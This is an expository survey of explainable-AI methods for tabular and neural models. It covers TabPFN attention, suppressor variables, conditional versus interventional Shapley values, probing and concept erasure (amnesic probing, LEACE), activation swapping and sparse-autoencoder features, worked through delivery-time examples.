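In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi examined TabPFN's attention as well as its predictions. On their basic table, which had 1,500 training rows, two informative columns and six random ones, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.974. At layer 3, attention went mainly to the label token. It spread across the columns in the middle layers and was concentrated on the two informative ones by layer 12. Those two columns still received the most attention when the table had up to 512 columns in total.

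That is suggestive, but attention to a column is weak evidence that the output uses it. In an attention layer, token $p$ receives the sum

$$\sum_g \alpha_{pg}\,v_g,$$

where $\alpha_{pg}$ is the attention weight on token $g$ and $v_g$ is the message from that token. A weight of 0.9 on a message of size 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a message of size 5 contributes 0.5. Later layers can also cancel a message.

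*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines TabPFN-2.5, which has three attention heads in each layer. Each head computes its own set of attention weights. Two heads in the first layer had almost equally concentrated attention, but disabling one changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head on the task tested, while disabling the other had almost no effect.

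Low attention is no better evidence that the model has stopped encoding a column. In Hu and Ghelichi's table, attention in the middle layers was spread across the columns, so the answer token could have picked up information from the noise columns before attention moved away from them. Each column's token also carries its contents forward through skip connections, whether or not other tokens attend to it.

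Hu and Ghelichi come closest to examining how hidden layers represent columns known to be irrelevant. They reduced the activations of TabPFN's column tokens to two dimensions and plotted them. Informative and random columns overlapped at layer 3 but formed separate groups at layer 12. The activations distinguish the two kinds of column, but the plots don't show whether they still encode the random columns' values. The groups could look the same whether TabPFN erased those values or kept them and marked the columns as irrelevant. Probing the activations for the values would distinguish these possibilities.

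Correlated columns make attention still harder to interpret. When Hu and Ghelichi added nonlinear transformations of the informative columns, the AUC stayed high but attention shifted towards the new columns. When they added eight, one of the two original columns no longer ranked in the top two by Shapley value. A low score for that column would not reliably show whether it determines the target.

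Changing the messages gives better evidence that a model uses a column than reading the attention weights does. Using 128 tables in which one column out of ten was relevant, Zhao and colleagues weakened the messages from one pair of columns at a time by 10% in TabPFN v2, left the attention weights unchanged, and reran the rest of the network. In the last layer, weakening the messages in the query rows changed the model's coefficients for the same pair 2.3 times as much when the pair contained the relevant column, after adjusting for the size of the least-squares coefficients. The output therefore depends more on messages from relevant columns, but the experiment does not show where in the network TabPFN identifies those columns.

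Altering the attention can also change predictions. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) adjusted TabPFN v2's attention to favour columns according to a causal graph, without retraining. This raised the AUC by 0.011 on artificial data whose distribution changed between the context and the queries, while a random graph brought no gain.

### Compared with a perceptron trained on one table

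Leftover weights explain what the network in the worked example retained, but not what a tabular foundation model retains. A perceptron has separate weights for each column, whereas Mitra applies the same initial weights to every column. The account digit and the distance therefore enter Mitra in the same way, and only the context indicates which one matters.

Models with a token for each cell therefore probably keep irrelevant columns readable in those columns' own tokens, at least in the early layers. It is less clear whether the answer token also contains them. Models that compress each row have less room to store irrelevant columns. For example, TabPFN-3 uses 512 numbers for a row but accepts up to 2,000 columns. By the width rule, a linear probe on those numbers could recover 2,000 uncorrelated columns with an average $R^2$ of at most 0.26.

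TabPFN also allows a cleaner experiment than a perceptron, which would have to be retrained for each new target. A researcher could add a column $d$ to the table with $z = a \cdot b + c$ and probe the answer token for $d$ at each layer. The researcher could then change only the target values in the context, so that $d$ became relevant, and repeat the probe. Any difference would come from the change of target, because the weights and input columns would stay the same. Running the same test on a randomly initialised TabPFN would show how much of $d$ reaches the answer token without pretraining.

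It is also easier to test whether a column helps prediction with TabPFN. The user deletes the column from the context and the queries, then runs the model again. Because the model isn't retrained, variation between training runs can't obscure the result, although chance differences between held-out rows can still hide a small effect.

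## When an unrelated column earns a high importance score

A noise column gets its importance score from chance patterns, so the score shrinks as the table grows. A suppressor is a column that is also unrelated to the target, but even the best possible model needs it to cancel noise in another column, so its score stays high however much data there is.

### A column that cancels noise

Suppose the delivery company wants to estimate how long its couriers spend driving. One column holds the total time from accepting an order to delivering it, and another holds the time the courier waited at the restaurant. With all times measured as differences from their averages, and with $z$ for driving and $d$ for waiting,

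$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Driving and waiting times are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The waiting column is unrelated to the target $z$, so using it alone predicts $z$ no better than guessing the average, which has a squared error of 1. Using the total time alone reduces the error to 0.5. Subtracting the waiting time from the total gives the target exactly, $x_1 - x_2 = z$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two equations to show that a linear model may have to give a suppressor a large weight.

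A network that predicts driving time this well has to use the waiting column, but a probe cannot distinguish it from an unused one. If the network worked by hand trains on this target from the same starting weights, its first two hidden units become

$$h_1 = 0.55x_1 - 0.65x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.45x_1 - 0.35x_2.$$

The output is $h_1 + h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and a linear probe recovers the waiting time as $5.5h_2 - 4.5h_1$. The probe's $R^2$ is 1, as it was when the output ignored $x_2$. Only the output's slope with respect to $x_2$ distinguishes the two cases, since it was 0 then and is −1 now. A suppressor, like the first coin in the XOR example, does not have to be readable. If a layer has a single unit equal to $x_1 - x_2$, that unit carries no information about the waiting time.

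For an order whose total time is 3 minutes above average and whose waiting time is 2 minutes above average, the scores are:

| Score | Total time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Slope of the output | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion to the average (min) | 3 | −2 |
| Permutation, squared error (min²) | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in squared error after refitting without the column (min²) | 1 | 0.5 |
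| Covariance with the prediction (min²) | 1 | 0 |

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many importance scores on a similar two-class problem. Slopes, permutation importance, integrated gradients and the two common versions of the Shapley value all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The few methods that give it zero use the relationship between each column and the target or the prediction across the data. One of these, the Pattern method, uses the covariance in the last row of the table.

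Looking only at the highest scores does not solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative column's. Permutation scores, unlike weights, do not depend on the units of measurement, but a suppressor's permutation score can still be close to the informative column's. If the standard deviation of waiting times were 3 minutes instead of 1, the permutation scores would be 20 for the total time and 18 for the waiting time.

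### Whether importance should require association

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that a column should receive a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed association as a prerequisite for importance, on the grounds that people easily misread a suppressor's score.

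They base their argument on what people want from the scores. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct for that. A doctor who sees a high score for age might reject a sound model, and a researcher might look for a nonexistent effect of age on the disease. Someone who wants to change an outcome could also waste effort changing a suppressor, which doesn't affect it.

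In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give an example in which the misreading would be absurd. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but it helps to interpret the glucose reading. With the noise level and the 15% rate of diabetes in the example, a reading of 140 means a 93% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate and a 2% chance after 100 grams. Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

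Others hold that a score should reflect what the model does. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how those quantities are related in the outside world. On this view, the waiting column's score is justified because changing the entry changes the prediction.

The two sides consider different changes. If a restaurant keeps a courier waiting five minutes longer, the total time and the waiting time both rise by five minutes, and the predicted driving time stays the same. If someone adds five minutes only to the waiting time in the table, the prediction falls by five minutes. Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" a suppressor, because a real change in one can leave the output unaffected. Janzing and colleagues consider the effect of editing the table entry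 alone.

A common test of importance scores is to remove or scramble the columns with high scores and check that accuracy falls. Haufe and colleagues object that suppressors pass this test too. Their objection is good if the score is supposed to reveal something about the target, but the fall in accuracy does show that the model relies on the column. The company could not learn this from a score of zero for waiting time. If the app stopped recording waiting times and filled in the average instead, the network's squared error would rise from 0 to 1, no better than always guessing the average driving time.

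The disagreement matters in practice when the suppressor is a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose $z$ is an applicant's skill, $x_1$ is a test score that also reflects a bias $d$ related to sex, and $x_2$ records that bias. The model $x_1 - x_2$ removes the bias, and its predictions are independent of $x_2$. An auditor who deleted $x_2$ because of its high score would bring the bias back, because the refitted model would predict $x_1/2$, which has a correlation of 0.71 with $d$. But the original model also gives different predictions to two applicants with the same test score and different values of $x_2$. If a rule forbids that, the auditor needs an importance score that shows the model uses $x_2$.

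The case where the target is the XOR of two coin flips is a stronger objection to requiring association. Each flip is independent of the target, so the statistical association property requires a score of zero for both, although together they determine the target. That requirement is poorly suited to discovering unknown interactions between genes, which Haufe and colleagues list among the purposes of importance scores.

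Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one column at a time is not enough. Their example is the product of two coin flips. Neither flip alone helps predict the product if the sides of each coin count as 1 and −1, though the paper codes them as 1 and 0. They propose a version of the Shapley value that sets the other columns to their values instead of observing them. Setting the total time by hand breaks its link with driving and waiting, so the waiting time no longer helps predict the driving time and scores zero. The coin flips still get credit, because setting one coin does not stop the other from affecting the product.

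This version handles both examples, but it requires a diagram of which columns cause which others, and drawing one usually takes expert knowledge. Its scores also may not add up to the prediction. For the order in the table, the total time scores 1.25 and the waiting time scores 0, but the prediction is 1.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish five senses in which a column can matter and treat none of them as the correct one. The table applies these senses to the waiting time, one of the coin flips, and the order amount that the network ignores in the first delivery example.

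| Sense of "matters" | Waiting time | One coin flip | Order amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: changing the entry changes the output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marginal: it is associated with the target on its own | No | No | Yes |
| Conditional: it adds information once the other columns are known | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk-based: the lowest achievable error rises without it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causal: setting it in the world changes the target's distribution | No | No | No |

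In the coin flip example, turning over one coin reverses every result, but half the results are still 1, so the distribution stays the same. This explains the last answer. Even a causal definition can miss an interaction if it considers one column at a time.

Requiring an association with the target is therefore too strict as a general rule for importance, but it is a sensible check before anyone treats a score as a discovery about the target. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer, a doctor and a regulator may need different kinds of explanation. Methods that meet their requirement can also be applied to a growing range of models. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extended the Pattern method to models that add up a separate curve for each column in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, and used it to separate suppression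 from real associations in the COMPAS data and in hospital records.

### Salient inputs

A column might also score highly because its values stand out, whether or not the network learned anything about it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this in February 2026 with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a pale, see-through watermark to some of the photographs and trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on three versions of the data:

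- In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same confounding but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced images scored 0.89 on both.

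The researchers then applied five attribution methods to each test image, with and without the watermark. The methods were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values), deconvolution and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each result, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and 1 without it, regardless of how the network had been trained.

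Across the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned to treat the watermark as a clue explained only 2% to 3%. A second experiment, with 30,000 images of animals and vehicles, varied the brightness of the whole image. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter images, regardless of training.

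Clark and colleagues compared the attribution maps with the output of an edge-detection filter and the raw pixel values, neither of which involves a network. The presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation in the filter's output and 51% in the pixel values, so the attribution maps behaved much like simple descriptions of the image. Running the five methods on networks with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the network's design and how much from training.

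The small difference in importance scores between confounded and balanced training is the study's best evidence, because the two kinds of network clearly differed in how they used the watermark. The results for networks trained without watermarks are less convincing. The watermark's importance scores were highest for these networks, but the scores may have been correct, because the watermark did affect their predictions. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones.

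Part of the effect comes from how the methods calculate scores. Integrated gradients averages the slopes between a baseline and the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. If the baseline is black, coded as 0, a brighter pixel gets a larger score even when the slope is the same. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that dark pixels had the high values, which left the images and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. The watermark then lowered the ratio instead of raising it for Gradient SHAP and one form of relevance propagation, and also for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced networks.

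The same problem can arise in a table. Suppose express orders arrive 5 minutes sooner than standard ones, and a column codes express as 1 and standard as 0. Gradient times input gives this column a score of −5 minutes for an express order and 0 for a standard one. With the codes swapped, the scores are 0 for the express order and 5 for the standard one, although the predictions are the same. Subtracting the column's average from the input before multiplying removes the problem. If half the orders are express, the scores are −2.5 for an express order and 2.5 for a standard one under either coding.

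The findings about edges and contrast do not apply to tables, because a table has no neighbouring pixels. The study also tested only one type of network and did not include permutation importance, which does not change when the codes are swapped. The study is a good reason to check each column's baseline and coding, but it does not show that the size of a column's values is the main influence on importance scores for tables.

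### Shapley values for correlated columns

Correlation can also earn a column credit although the model never reads it, as the Shapley value for the order amount showed. That score came from the conditional version, which averages the prediction over rows that match the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

The interventional version, also called marginal, keeps the known values and draws the rest from the whole table, ignoring their relationship with the known ones:

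$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right].$$

Take the model $f = x_1$ and suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal columns with a correlation of 0.8. For a row with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the expected predictions and the resulting scores are:

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ known | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
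| **Score for $x_1$** | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Score for $x_2$** | 0.4 | 0 |

The conditional score for $x_2$ is the average of its effect when added first, 0.8, and its effect when added second, 0. Janzing and colleagues use a similar example, with two identical columns, to argue that conditional scores are wrong because they assign importance to a column that cannot affect the output.

The weakness of the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on combinations of values that hardly ever occur, which *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates with a plot of two correlated columns. In the example, when the interventional version keeps $x_1 = 1$ and draws $x_2$ from the whole table, $x_2$ is below −1 in 16% of the draws, compared with about 0.1% of real rows with $x_1 = 1$. The linear model $f = x_1$ is unaffected, but a neural network may behave unpredictably on such rows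 because it had almost none to learn from.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each version suits a different purpose. They describe interventional scores as "true to the model" because they credit only columns that affect its output, and conditional scores as "true to the data" because they also reflect how the columns vary together.

A linear model was trained to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional Shapley values gave it no credit, but conditional Shapley values gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with the inputs.

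Neither version solves the suppressor problem. For the order in the first table, the interventional version gives the waiting time a score of −2 minutes. In the conditional version, learning the waiting time first doesn't change the expected driving time, but learning it second lowers it from 1.5 to 1. Averaging the two changes gives a score of −0.25. "True to the data" is therefore a weaker standard than the one Haufe and colleagues propose.

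### Choosing a score to fit the question

For auditing a model, the interventional version is usually the better choice because it shows which columns the output responds to. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of checking whether a model depends on body mass index or weight. Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's highest-scoring columns to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed for a linear model, since the interventional score exactly equals the change in output from setting a column to its average.

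The conditional version can still help an auditor look for proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which a lender discriminates by neighbourhood without using race directly. If the auditor has data on race, the conditional version can give race a score even though the model never received it. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary correlations can reveal such proxies too. The score does not show whether the lender's model discriminates, since a column can receive one just because it is correlated with a legitimate input.

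The choice is less settled than this division suggests. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because they distrust scores that depend on impossible combinations of values.

An auditor who has only the data and the predictions also cannot tell which of two identical columns a lender's model uses, because the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give the same predictions. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained a tabular foundation model to estimate Shapley values from only the data and the predictions. They describe its estimates as true to the data, but those estimates cannot establish whether a particular model uses a particular column.

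The conditional version is often more useful for learning about the world, because which of several correlated columns a model relies on may be almost arbitrary. In another test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to keep only some of a group of correlated columns. Ranking the genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. The interventional ranking improved when they switched to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes.

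A researcher can use such a ranking to pick candidates for experiments, but it doesn't prove that any of them is a cause. Testing each candidate's association with the target would help catch suppressors, but it would also reject columns that matter only in combination, like the coin flips.

To choose what to measure, the company needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by no longer recording a column. Neither version measures this directly, but the company can find out by refitting the model without the column. *xplainfi* describes this as the column's incremental value when the others are already available. By this standard, waiting time is worth recording even though it is unrelated to driving time, because dropping it raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5. But if two columns are near-copies, each has almost no incremental value because the other can replace it, so the company should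 also test the model without both before it stops recording either.

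## Testing whether encoded information is used

Ravichander and colleagues, who recovered tense from networks that did not need it, also measured how much a probe's accuracy depends on whether the network needs the property. The networks' task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of 392,702. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of equal size in which the property varied.

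They then probed each network with new sentences in which the property varied, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words in a sentence.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property fixed | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property fixed |
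|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Across the four kinds of network with pretrained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent each word at the input), fixing the property lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Much of the information came from these vectors. Starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy far more than fixing the property did.

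Ravichander and colleagues rightly conclude that probes should not be used to pinpoint the information a model relies on, but their experiment with fixed properties does not show that the outputs did not depend on tense. Training only on the past tense does not penalize a network for responding to tense. If $x_2$ had been zero in every training row of the network worked by hand, training would have left $w_2$ at its starting value, and the output would have ended at $x_1 + 1.3x_2$. That output changes whenever $x_2$ varies, even though the task does not need $x_2$.

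Their second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained networks to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. A network that responded strongly to *c* would have made errors in training, yet probes still detected the letter well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but encoded *c* less clearly, which fits the earlier results on width.

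### Removing a direction

A direct test of use is to remove a property from the hidden layer and run the rest of the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe with weights $p$ and deleted its direction from every list of activations:

$$h' = h - \frac{p^\top h}{p^\top p}\,p.$$

They repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing the most common value. Any damage to a layer can hurt the predictions, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the network the true value of the property and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovered, they took this as evidence that losing the property had caused the drop.

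They tested BERT, a language model, which identified 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Guessing the most common value | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

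The probe could detect where phrases began, but removing that information did not hurt performance. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property hurt performance.

However, repeated deletion can remove far more than the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the part-of-speech test and needed 765 deletions. These lowered BERT's accuracy to 14.6%, but 765 random deletions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so this run gave no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Mean projection and LEACE, which use each class's average activations, needed only 45 deletions. They lowered accuracy to 65.4% and 71.0%, while 45 random deletions left it at about 94%.

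In the worked network, the effect of deleting a direction depends on which direction is chosen. When $x_2$ rises by 1, the hidden layer moves by $w_2 = (-0.15, 0.15, -0.3)$. A probe's weights point in a different direction because they also have to cancel $x_1$. Several sets of weights recover $x_2$ exactly, and standard least-squares software returns the smallest, about $(-0.36, 2.24, -2.03)$. Deleting the direction of these weights changes the output from $x_1$ to $x_1 - 0.20x_2$. The output now depends on $x_2$, which it had ignored, because the two $x_2$ terms no longer cancel. Deleting the direction of $w_2$ instead removes $x_2$ from the hidden layer completely and leaves the output at $x_1$.

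The same distinction matters when a researcher compares the layer's directions with the next layer's weights. Here the output weights are $v = (1, 1, 0)$. The product $v \cdot w_2$ is 0, which correctly shows that $x_2$ has no effect, but the product of $v$ with the probe's weights is 1.89, which wrongly suggests that it does. The comparison should therefore use the direction in which the column moves the activations. In a nonlinear network this direction varies between rows, and it can be estimated by changing the column's value slightly in each row.

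### Damage to correlated columns

For a table, the value of the column is known for every row, which makes removal simple. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the smallest change that removes all linear information about a known value $z$ is to regress the layer on $z$ and subtract the fitted part:

$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}\,(z - \bar z).$$

If the output is a weighted sum of the activations, the prediction changes in the same way:

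$$\hat y' = \hat y - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}\,(z - \bar z).$$

The prediction therefore changes only if it is correlated with the column, which is not the same as the network using the column. Suppose the order amount in the delivery table has a correlation of 0.6 with the number of items and none with distance. The table below compares removal with shuffling the column in the input. The last row uses the network that estimates driving time by subtracting waiting time from total time.

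| Column | Does the network use it? | Rise in squared error after shuffling | Rise in squared error after removal from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Yes | 72 | 36 |
| Order amount | No | 0 | 1.44 |
| Waiting time | Yes | 2 | 0 |

Removing the encoded information gives the wrong answer for the last two columns. The order amount appears to be used because removing it also removes the part of the item count that it predicts. The waiting time appears to be unused because accurate predictions of driving time are uncorrelated with it.

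Elazar and colleagues' second control would not reveal the mistake about the order amount, because a retrained output layer that receives the amount can add back exactly what the removal subtracted. Accuracy would then recover fully.

When a yes-or-no attribute is associated with a yes-or-no target, some damage or some leftover is unavoidable, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove. Suppose that a removal left no linear trace of the attribute among rows with the same target. The average activations would then be $m_1$ for rows where the target is yes and $m_0$ for the others, whatever the attribute. If the share of rows with a positive target differs by $\beta$ between the attribute's two groups, the groups' average activations differ by

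$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Removing the attribute from the table as a whole requires this difference to be zero. Unless $\beta$ is zero, $m_1$ must then equal $m_0$, so the layer loses its linear information about the target. Any removal that preserves some of that information must leave the attribute readable within at least one target class.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Removing information about the tube separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE. They also mention SPLINCE, a method that keeps the covariance between the layer and the target. These methods limit the damage to the task, but because they are designed to protect the target, they are a poor test of whether predicting it depended on the attribute.

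*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores removal on completeness (how thoroughly it changes the intended property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity. Linear removal can be incomplete when more than one layer follows, because later layers may use nonlinearly encoded information that it leaves behind.

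### Swapping activations between rows

Removal tests whether the output needs some information. To test whether changing that information is enough to change the output, a researcher can swap activations instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also distinguishes between these two tests. To do the swap, the researcher runs rows A and B through the network, then reruns B with some of its activations replaced by A's. To test one column, the researcher can make A a copy of B with only that column changed.

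In a perceptron without skip connections, swapping the whole layer gives exactly the same prediction as changing the column in the input. Swapping is therefore informative mainly when it changes part of the layer. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the new activations are

$$h_B' = h_B + (u^\top h_A - u^\top h_B)\,u.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping activations along a direction can create an effect that the network does not normally have. In the worked network, the third hidden unit carries a trace of $x_2$, but the output does not depend on that unit. The output depends on activations along $(1, 1, 0)$, which $x_2$ does not change. The direction $u = (0.5, 0.5, -0.71)$ combines $(1, 1, 0)$ with the third unit. If $x_2$ is 1 higher in row A than in row B, swapping along $u$ raises the output by 0.21, because the swap turns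 part of the difference in the third unit into a change in the first two.

Swapping the whole layer reveals the problem, because the output doesn't change. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a layer add up to the effect of swapping all of it. In this example, swapping the rest of the layer lowers the output by 0.21. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest changes the output in the opposite direction, so a larger effect is not evidence of a purer representation.

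Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in language models when they trained the direction to produce a large effect. On one movie-review task, the trained direction moved a small model's output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input removed most of the excess across the models they tested. They propose comparing the effect of every learned direction with that of swapping the whole layer.

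### Backup copies

If a network holds the same information twice, removing one copy may have no effect. Suppose two hidden units both equal the distance, and the next layer computes the larger of the two. Setting only one unit to zero leaves the prediction unchanged, but setting both to zero changes it.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in language models. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another made up for part of the damage. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it can't be explained only by dropout forcing the network to cope with missing units. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main components, then measuring which of the others have become important.

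A network can also compensate for a removed part without having a second copy of the information. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard size, so removing one part makes the others larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling offsets about 30% of the direct effect of a removed attention head, on average. The value used to replace an activation can also mislead, because a zero may lie outside the range the network normally produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how far such replacements move the activations from that range.

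LEACE removes all linear copies of a column within one layer together. In a perceptron without skip connections, no other copy can bypass that layer, but with skip connections one may. Changing the column in the input avoids this problem because it alters every copy.

### Features that serve only the probe

Activations in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers split them into features, which are meant to have one meaning each. In August 2026, Palit, Draye and colleagues did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* using transcoders, small networks that imitate part of a model with many features, few of which are active at once. For each text, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's choice of the next token. They then removed features that contributed to only one of these, or to both.

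The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. A higher score means the probe detects more of the property.

| Features removed | Toxicity: probe's score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe's score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
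| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity probe relied heavily on features that could be removed without changing the model's next token. For truthfulness, the probe's features were less separate from those that determined the output, and removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing those features barely affected the truthfulness probe, so the experiment could not separate the features the probe used from those that determined the output.

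The share of changed tokens is a coarse measure. A token's probability could fall from 90% to 60% and it would still be the most likely token, so the 0% for toxicity does not rule out smaller effects.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, using random sets of features of the same size as a control. They told a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe's weights, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the output. In five runs with sets of 23 features, removing features that ranked high on both measures reversed 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1.0% for random features.

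The probe-only features therefore had some effect in that experiment. The two lists depend on where the researchers set the cutoff, and a feature just outside the top group for the output may still affect the output.

### Explaining a tabular network through hidden features

Features can also be part of a tabular network's design. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, insert a sparse autoencoder between a perceptron's last hidden layer and its output. The autoencoder rewrites the activations $h$ as a list of features $s$, most of which should be zero for any given row, and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from them:

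$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh + b), \qquad \hat h = M^\top s.$$

Training takes four steps:

1. Train the perceptron to predict the target, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.
2. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct the last hidden layer, with a penalty on the features' activations.
3. Freeze both and retrain the output weights $W$ to make predictions from $\hat h$ instead of $h$.
4. Multiply the two linear steps to get a single set of weights, $W' = WM^\top$, which connects the features directly to the output.

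The score for each class is then a weighted sum of the features. To describe a feature, Elhadri and colleagues find the rows that activate it most strongly and search for a simple rule that fits them. On the *Adult* table, where the task is to predict income, one feature was strongly active for 11,968 people. Its rule, "not married, at most 37.5 years old and education level below 12", covered 61% of these people.

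The autoencoder reduced accuracy only slightly. On *Adult*, XNNTab had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.795, compared with 0.796 for an ordinary perceptron and 0.787 for a decision tree. On *Covertype*, a table about forests, XNNTab scored 0.878 and logistic regression scored 0.476.

Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, which is an overstatement. A rule that covers 61% of the rows leaves the others unexplained, and it describes which rows activate a feature without showing which columns cause the activation. "Not married" might appear in a rule only because it is correlated with age. The explanations can also be long, because a typical prediction on *Adult* has about 29 active features. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), notes that several rules are redundant.

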